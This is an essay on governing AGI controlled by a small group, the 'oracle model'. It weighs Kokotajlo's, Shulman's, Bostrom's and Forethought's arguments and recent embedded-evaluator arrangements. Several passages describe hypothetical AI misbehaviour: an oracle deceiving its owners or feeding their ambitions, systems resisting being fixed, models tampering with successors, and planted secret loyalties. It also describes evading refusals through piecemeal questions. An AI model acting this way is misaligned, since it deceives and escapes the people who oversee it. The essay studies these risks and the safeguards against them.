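Kokotajlo expects that a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the latest AI systems were aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports, then decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies cost too much. These people would also badly want to conclude that the systems were safe. He thinks the most likely result is misaligned superhuman systems that the people in charge believe are aligned.

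One decision on his list would be especially harmful to an oracle. When the AI produces research that is politically very inconvenient for the people in charge, or that most people in 2024 would have thought crazy, they can accept the finding or retrain the system until it stops reporting it. If they retrain it, later users get a machine that has learned to avoid certain true answers, and those users cannot tell which ones.

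The chance of finding a fault can depend heavily on how many people look for it. Suppose each researcher has only a 0.1% chance of finding a subtle fault, independently of the others (an invented figure). Thirty researchers would then have about a 3% chance of finding it. Kokotajlo thinks that giving outsiders access would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. In this example, that would mean 300 to 30,000 researchers, who would have a chance of between 26% and almost 100%. The real gain would be smaller because outsiders would duplicate some of one another's work. They might also find the fault but fail to convince the small group, which Kokotajlo concedes would still make the decisions.

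Kokotajlo also explains why the group would want the president inside it. If an employee exposed the project, a president who knew nothing about it might shut it down, while one who was already involved would regard the employee as a traitor. But the president would provide little oversight of safety, because he would lack the expertise to evaluate the evidence and would hesitate to bring in specialists who might leak.

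This argument is stronger for agents than for oracles. Kokotajlo worries most about systems that have wide permissions and try to prevent people from fixing them. An oracle in a sealed room has fewer ways to stop people from fixing it, so a mistake about its alignment should do less harm. But it could still give dishonest answers, and a closed group has fewer people to question its answers.

Misuse would make an oracle's dishonesty harder to catch. Members of the group who ask it for a plan to seize power can't show the plan to generals, lawyers or foreign experts for a second opinion. They have to rely on the machine when it would gain most by deceiving them. An oracle with aims of its own might therefore advance them best by encouraging its owners' worst ambitions.

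### Why he gave up on good people getting there first

Kokotajlo used to hold a view close to the one behind the oracle model. He thought openness would lead to an intense race, won by someone who neglected safety or used AGI aggressively to take power. The best protection seemed to be for good people to build AGI first.

He changed his mind about the race because he came to believe that rivals would go as fast as they could whether or not anyone announced progress. He also expects the Chinese government, the most important rival, to learn about a secret American AGI even if the American public doesn't. The Manhattan Project was similarly hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy would therefore mainly hide an AGI project from the people best placed to hold it to account.

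He also stopped thinking that good character would be enough. In one of his examples, the people in charge of AGI would like to hand power back to the public, but they fear being put on trial for reckless decisions they made along the way. So they ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. An oracle would be enough for this, because the example requires only good advice, not robots, soldiers or AI workers. Nobody in it set out to become a tyrant. Each further question could seem like a reasonable precaution, and they may never notice that they have decided to keep power.

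Kokotajlo's list of ways that alignment can fail includes a system that does exactly what its creators wanted, when those creators were selfish, vain or careless about risk. An engineer who inspected it would find no fault. Kokotajlo argued that the situation would be chaotic enough to tempt good people, though not that they would certainly give in, and that a real alternative exists in which nobody gains so much power. He said he was not confident in his new view, though more confident in it than in any particular policy.

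A commenter on his post doubted the alternative, arguing that whoever decides a superintelligence's goals will hold the power, even if they promise to make it loyal to humanity, since the promise depends on their being nice. The commenter also argued that if the developers went public and tried to set up a democratic process, the government would take it over, or the process would work as badly as existing elections do. On this view, everyone has to rely on some version of premise 4, including people who reject the oracle model.

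The objection is weaker against an oracle, because its makers don't have to give it a complete set of goals for the world. Other people can decide later what to do with its answers, but only if the controlling group lets them see those answers.

### Law, colleagues and the race

People who favor a trusted few argue, among other things, that the law would still restrain the group. This argument is stronger for an oracle than for an AI workforce, because an oracle's owners need people to carry out their plans, and people, unlike AI workers, fear prison. But South Korea's Constitutional Court was able to remove President Yoon from office in April 2025 because his martial law decree had already failed. If it had succeeded, he might have had a say in who sat on the court.

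The law is also least reliable against the members whom nonplus considers most dangerous. An American president can pardon people for federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts. A president who joined the controlling group could protect its other members with pardons, which no company could do.

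The United States also had not put strong legal limits on the companies by late 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on September 29 at which President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. It recommended internal controls and left audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority would receive reports or be able to impose penalties. Görgen is a critic of the agreement, but a commitment that no one enforces gives little support to an argument that relies on legal restraint.

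Defenders can also say that the members would restrain one another. A scientist might refuse to approve a politician's question, and a politician might expose a scientist's private project. This could work fairly well for an oracle, since a few colleagues can read every question before anyone enters it, while they could never review every action of a million agents.

dw2 (2025), in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, doubts that a few powerful owners would keep one another in check. The post is about rival owners of near-AGI systems, not colleagues who share one machine, but the problem is similar. There may be plenty for everyone, yet each owner can reasonably fear that another will attack first, especially if a new advance gives one of them a brief advantage. The post blames these incentives and says the owners needn't be particularly bad people.

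Two members of the group may each try to seize the machine even if both would rather share power. Suppose each values sharing power at 10, losing everything at 0, and seizing the machine first at 6, because seizing it is risky and unpleasant. A member who holds back gets 10 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, so holding back is better only if the other is more than 60% likely to do the same. A member who thinks the other is only 50% likely to hold back will seize the machine, despite preferring that neither did. The other can anticipate this, and so has even less reason to hold back.

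Long acquaintance and shared rules might keep that confidence well above 60%. But the members would also ask the oracle for advice, and one might ask how likely the others were to betray the group. An honest answer of 45% could itself cause a betrayal, much as a published forecast can start a bank run.

Perhaps the strongest reply is that a race would be worse. Even someone who expects a small group to abuse its power occasionally may prefer that to many laboratories hurrying to build machines that none of them can control. Cotra wants to prevent any company from becoming so powerful, but she accepts part of this argument. She considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none can dominate, and objects that a tighter race leaves less room for work on alignment and control.

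Kokotajlo's response, that the race is already happening, is convincing for 2026, when the leading companies are months apart and secrecy would not slow any of them down. It is much less convincing for the original picture, in which one laboratory is years ahead and could take its time. In that case the defender's reply about the race is strong, and they could argue that the laboratory should put protecting its lead above almost everything else.

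But the same lead weakens the other replies. With no rival machine, outsiders can't check the oracle's advice or defend themselves against its plans, and a government that depends on it will be reluctant to prosecute its owners. A three-year lead gives the laboratory time to make its machine safe, but it also gives the owners time to use it against people who have nothing comparable. A shorter lead would limit what they could do with the machine but leave them less time to discover that it was deceiving them.

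## Wider access and outside oversight as alternatives

Premise 5 is that wide access to AGI would be more dangerous than control by a few. Other arrangements are possible besides the two that defenders of this premise usually compare, a closed project and one that gives everybody everything. A company can release its models in stages and keep the power to withdraw them. A few people can run the AGI while many others watch them. Investors around the world can own it together.

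### Learning from each release

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems to the public so that developers and society learn from each one. OpenAI argues for this approach because it expects AGI to arrive gradually. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". A developer releases a model, sees how people misuse it and fixes the weaknesses before building a stronger one. Schools, courts and employers also get used to AI while its mistakes still do fairly little harm.

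Developers would discover a closed oracle's dangerous faults much more slowly than a public chatbot's. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one question in a million (an invented figure), a laboratory that asks 100 questions a day will wait about 27 years, on average, to see the first. A public chatbot that answers 100 million questions a day will give about 100 dangerous answers daily. The public bears the risk of those answers, which may be acceptable if each does a little damage, but not if one of them could start an epidemic.

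In 2023, Achiam gave two reasons for no longer opposing releases. Besides the safety lessons, he had come to believe that safety requires everyone affected by a technology to negotiate how much risk is acceptable, and people can't negotiate over a machine they have never heard of. Letting the public use AI was at least part of an answer to his old question of how everyone could have a say.

He also observed that most people seemed to agree the products were safe enough for everyday tasks. But users can judge only the risks they can see, such as a chatbot inventing facts. They have no way to notice a secret loyalty, or an ability that matters only to a terrorist. The public could also learn that a machine exists, and what it can do, without being allowed to use it.

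thezvi supports iterative deployment for current models, provided that developers also use it to find out when to stop. But he thinks the main effects of releasing ChatGPT had little to do with learning about safety. The release set off a rush of investment in AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Developers can therefore learn about one model's faults from a release and, because of the same release, have less time to fix the next model's.

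### Altman on control by a few

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman said he worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future." He thought the fear of AI escaping human control might lead to control by a few, because people who want to protect the world may be willing to trade away a lot of liberty.

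That is a fair description of how someone might arrive at the closed oracle. But Altman runs one of the handful of companies, and OpenAI makes money when more people use its models. His argument against restricting AI also applies to rules that might drive customers away from OpenAI. SiliconANGLE took his remarks as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favors more regulation.

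Using a model is also different from controlling it. A person with a ChatGPT account has no vote on what OpenAI trains next or whether it withdraws a model they rely on. OpenAI and Anthropic differ less on openness than TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* suggests when it contrasts Altman's support for open models with Anthropic's closed ones. Both companies keep the weights of their most powerful models private, though OpenAI has published the weights of two other models and Anthropic has published none.

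### An honest advisor for everyone

The researcher Carl Shulman makes a stronger case for wide access, based on what it could do for government. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, he imagines that researchers can show which AI systems have superhuman judgment and give consistently trustworthy advice. Anyone could then consult such a system, and everyone would know what it recommends.

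Officials would find it much harder to ignore good advice if it came from an advisor that everyone trusted. Shulman compares this to journalism. An editor will fire a reporter who invents an interview, because that breaks a clear rule, but a reporter who selects facts to favor one side usually keeps the job, because nobody agrees on how much selection is too much. Most bad political decisions are like the selective reporting, because experts disagree and the politician can claim to have made a reasonable judgment. Rejecting the trusted advisor's advice would look more like inventing an interview.

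He applies this to the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan would have asked an AI advisor about the first unexplained illnesses, and it would have told them to warn the national government and quarantine people. Keeping quiet after receiving that advice would have ruined their careers. In the United States, President Trump would have asked how to improve his chances of reelection. The advisor would have told him to spend far more on vaccines and to speed up testing with challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Conservatives suspicious of vaccines could have asked an AI built by conservatives, and it would have told them that refusing vaccines was killing their own voters. Honest advice about their own interests would have led all of these people to better decisions, even if they didn't care about the public good.

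Public advice would also change what politicians are blamed for. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on an untested vaccine that has a 50% chance of working and would save the country $100 billion if it did. The purchase is worth $40 billion on average, but a minister who expects to lose office if the vaccine fails may refuse to make it. If voters knew that a trusted advisor had recommended the purchase, they would be more likely to blame the minister for refusing it than for the bad luck of a failed vaccine.

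A president who consults a closed oracle faces no such pressure, because nobody else knows what it said. But Shulman's argument depends more on people reading the answers than on people asking the questions. A closed oracle's owners could publish its advice on vaccine spending and still refuse to let strangers ask it about viruses. They couldn't publish its estimates for the missile treaty, because that would help the other side.

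The argument also depends on an advisor that everyone has good reason to trust. When South Korean politicians all consulted Gemini in October 2026, each reported an answer that suited them, and voters could dismiss whichever they disliked. Shulman himself warns that some regimes would prefer a dishonest advisor. For example, Iran's clerics might notice that some AI systems weaken people's faith and others strengthen it, and choose the second kind for everyone, including themselves. Over time, they would come to believe their own propaganda. Giving everyone an advisor would not prevent this if the state chose which one they got.

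### Access that depends on the capability

An advisor that could explain how to contain any virus could also explain much about how to spread one, so information hazards remain even if every answer is honest. Computer security presents the same problem. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model could wreak havoc in the financial system and critical infrastructure if it fell into the wrong hands.

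This is a good reason to restrict some abilities, but a weak one for restricting all of them to the same few people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposes a separate rule for each of the abilities most useful in a coup:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, and few people should have them.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to people who protect critical systems, and more widely later.
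- The ability to do AI research should go to a project's employees and its auditors, so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty that the others are unable to detect.
- Most people should have access to strategic advice. If that would be too disruptive, company boards, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it.

Giving a capability to more independent people makes it harder for one group to overpower the rest, but also makes it more likely that a terrorist or a hostile state will obtain it. Forethought considers access by a single actor the worst case for coups. Denying everyone access is safe only if nobody can get around the safeguards, because a person who did would have exclusive access.

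The oracle model would give heads of state an advisor on wars and treaties that their own legislatures could not consult. Forethought's scheme would do nearly the opposite and share such an advisor widely, because a leader who has it alone can outplan everyone else.

Selective access also means that someone has to decide who gets the model. According to Mallaby, the Trump administration took over that decision for Mythos. A government has a reasonable claim to choose who should defend banks and power stations, but a head of state who hands out a tool for breaking into computers could also favor political allies or withhold it from critics.

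Checking who the users are isn't enough, because an engineer fixing a flaw in a bank's systems has to find it first, just as a thief would. Forethought therefore wants several parties to monitor even defensive work, to make sure the people who find flaws repair them.

### What Kokotajlo would disclose

Outside oversight is another way to limit a small group. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guesses that the public typically learns about a new AI capability three to nine months after it first exists inside a company. He proposes several ways to prevent companies from developing AGI in secret during such a gap.

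Chief executives would promise in public not to train AGI in secret. Once a company's models reached agreed scores on certain tests, it would have to publish the best results of its internal models, including unreleased ones. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. It would also publish and keep updating a safety case, a reasoned argument that its work isn't endangering people. Anyone could comment on it, and employees could criticize it online without asking permission.

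The company's leaders would still make the decisions, and it would not publish any weights. But the outside researchers could ask the machine questions, so the plan would widen access as well as add oversight. If each of the 10,000 had a 0.01% chance of attempting a serious misuse, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63%. If monitoring stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance of at least one success would be about 9.5%, almost the same as for the ten unmonitored insiders in the earlier calculation, who each had a 1% chance. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on the monitoring. A laboratory could reduce the risk by giving most of the researchers versions that won't discuss weapons, though they might then miss faults in the full version.

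Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner. He thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm, because the Chinese government will probably know what is happening anyway. A safety case also does little to help a rival build a faster model. His argument is weaker for information that is dangerous by itself, such as the news that a new method works, which a rival could learn from a published test score.

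### Checks on the people in charge

Forethought's report also proposes rules and technical checks aimed at the leaders of an AI project. A model's written guidelines would forbid it to help with a coup, and developers would train it to refuse. Someone planning a coup might get around this by asking for one small piece of help at a time.

An oracle's owner might ask which regiments are stationed near the capital, a week later how long the courts take to hear an emergency case, and the following month how banks freeze an account. A journalist could ask the same questions innocently. The report therefore recommends that people regularly review the logs for patterns and consider the user's role and duties. If an oracle answered only 100 questions a day, a small outside team could do this.

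Reviewing the logs will not reveal a model's secret loyalty to someone, because that person may never have to ask for anything improper. Auditors would have to examine the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. To make such a loyalty harder to plant, different teams would run different stages of training, and several people would check all the code.

After training, the developers would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one number. Several people would keep copies of the fingerprint. If the model's fingerprint later differed from theirs, they would know that someone had changed the weights. A match would show only that the weights were the same as when the fingerprint was made, so the check would not protect against somebody planting the loyalty before then.

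Finally, a team would try to defeat the whole system by planting a loyalty in the model or obtaining a version without safeguards. The most important attackers to imitate are senior executives, because they can demand access that a thief would have to steal.

These checks are weakest when one project is far ahead, as the oracle model assumes, because nobody outside then understands its methods well enough to audit it. The project could use its own AI to do the audit, but that AI might have the same secret loyalty. Several projects at a similar level could help check one another. Forethought therefore advises against creating a single national project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

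The report also admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards, but argues that well-established ones are hard to remove and that a leader can't cancel some of them alone, such as terms in a contract with the government. This should deter a leader who is only tempted to seize power, but would do less to stop one who has already decided to and has the machine's advice on how to do it.

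### Assessors inside the laboratories

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a workspace in its offices and access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators can see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto those conclusions. However, it can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

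That exception proved important the next month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that the assessors had been free to share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They were allowed to disclose this and to identify which findings depended on the redacted evidence. By contrast, METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

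Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, then wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the missing evidence. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it would not provide the unredacted report, because the information could speed up other developers. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also broadly accepted METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but the public has to take the reasons for that finding largely on trust.

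That trust has some basis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Assessors who were there only for show probably wouldn't have published the second conclusion.

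Before the six assessors arrived, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors over a report it dislikes. The criticism is right about authority but less convincing as a reason to do without assessors, since six people who can publish a disagreement are better than none.

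OpenAI's version gives outsiders less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and can request redactions. Transluce may report what it asked for and didn't get.

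Transluce's terms also bar it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A closed oracle would always be such a model, so assessors under the same terms could never publish anything about it, and the public could not oversee it. The assessors would give their full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee would then be the only outside check, and OpenAI's board fared badly when it confronted Altman in 2023.

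NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the program and praised the choice of assessors, but pointed out that it does not provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged on September 12.

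Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models because much of the danger may come before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor while only the company's staff are using it. Evaluators who tested only the finished product would arrive too late. A closed oracle would never be released, so evaluators would have to be present from the start and stay for as long as it ran.

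### Shared ownership

Twenty years after his email about oracles, Bostrom proposed dividing up the ownership of AGI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he suggests that one or more companies should build it, with shares open to people and governments around the world and regulation by the host government. He admits the model is very imperfect, but thinks it is more likely to be adopted than a new international body because it relies on existing property law.

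His example is AGI Corp, a publicly traded American company. Foreigners could buy shares, even if their governments were rivals of the United States, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. A rival that owned part of the company would gain from its success and have a little less reason to race or sabotage it. There could be one such company or several. If there were only one, governments might subsidize it and hold back its competitors.

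The shares would come in classes with different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, every share earns the same profit, but a Class A share carries 1 vote, a Class B share 10 and a Class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy Class A, while some of Class C might go to the founders. If the company issued 900 million Class A shares, 90 million Class B and 10 million Class C, Classes A and B would have 900 million votes each and Class C would have 10 billion. The owners of Class C would then hold 1% of the shares but about 85% of the votes. Bostrom wants voting rights to be widely distributed, but a company could adopt his share classes and still leave a few people in control.

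Bostrom responds to the objection that rich people would own most of AGI by comparing global shareholding with an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's stocks. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Global shareholding is slightly more equal by this measure, although someone too poor to buy shares would have no direct vote in either case.

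The more serious objection is that the host government could take over AGI Corp once it becomes valuable enough, or forbid it to sell to foreigners. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests treaties, public promises not to nationalize the company, and data centers in several countries. He also expects wealthy and powerful Americans who own shares to resist a seizure. But a president who could get decisive military power by seizing the company might accept the shareholders' anger.

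One of his suggestions, which doesn't depend on the government's goodwill, is to build the data centers so that they run only while they receive coded signals from enough foreign countries. If nine countries took part and four signals were required, at least six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut the data centers down. It would be difficult to persuade the United States to accept this, and to make sure that its engineers couldn't remove the mechanism.

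Shareholders also wouldn't necessarily get to use the machine or see what others asked it. The company would choose its customers. Bostrom thinks that if AI advances very quickly, much will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds key positions. He still hopes that decision-makers will later have superintelligent advisors to help them reform government. In 2005 he set aside the question of who may consult those advisors, and it remains open.

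### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who may ask | Who sees the questions | Who can stop the machine | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed oracle | The controlling group and its guests | The controlling group | The controlling group | The group abuses the machine or is deceived by it, and nobody outside finds out |
| Public access through a company | Almost anyone | The company | The company or its government | A user does great harm before the company closes the account |
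| Published weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Only the user | Nobody | A user does great harm, and nobody can recall the model |
| Selective access | Approved users | The company and other monitors | The company or its government | An approved user abuses it, or officials approve only their allies |
| Few operators, many overseers | The operators and monitored researchers | The operators and outside reviewers | The operators | Assessors give a warning, and the operators ignore it |
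| Open Global Investment | The company's customers | The company | The company, the host government or, in one version, a group of foreign governments | The host government seizes the company, or a few shareholders outvote the rest |

Premise 5 is most convincing as an argument against publishing the weights. It is weaker against public access through a company, because the company can still correct a mistake. It hardly applies to outside reviewers who can read the logs but can't question the machine. Admitting them adds no new users, so anyone who wants to exclude them has to argue that they would leak secrets or cause delays.

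Reviewers could also reduce the risk from insiders. If they stopped four in five attempts at misuse by the ten insiders in the worked example, the chance of at least one success would fall from 9.6% to about 2%. But this assumes that someone acts on what the reviewers find. Under the arrangements of late 2026, assessors can describe a danger, sometimes with the evidence removed, but the company decides what to do about it.

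Forethought proposes giving governments and companies a contractual right to veto each other's most dangerous projects. A second veto would help only if someone independent held it. In the original oracle model, the head of state is one of the oracle's users, so giving that leader the veto would add little. A legislature, a court or an allied country would be a better choice, but each would need to know enough about the oracle to judge when to use the veto.
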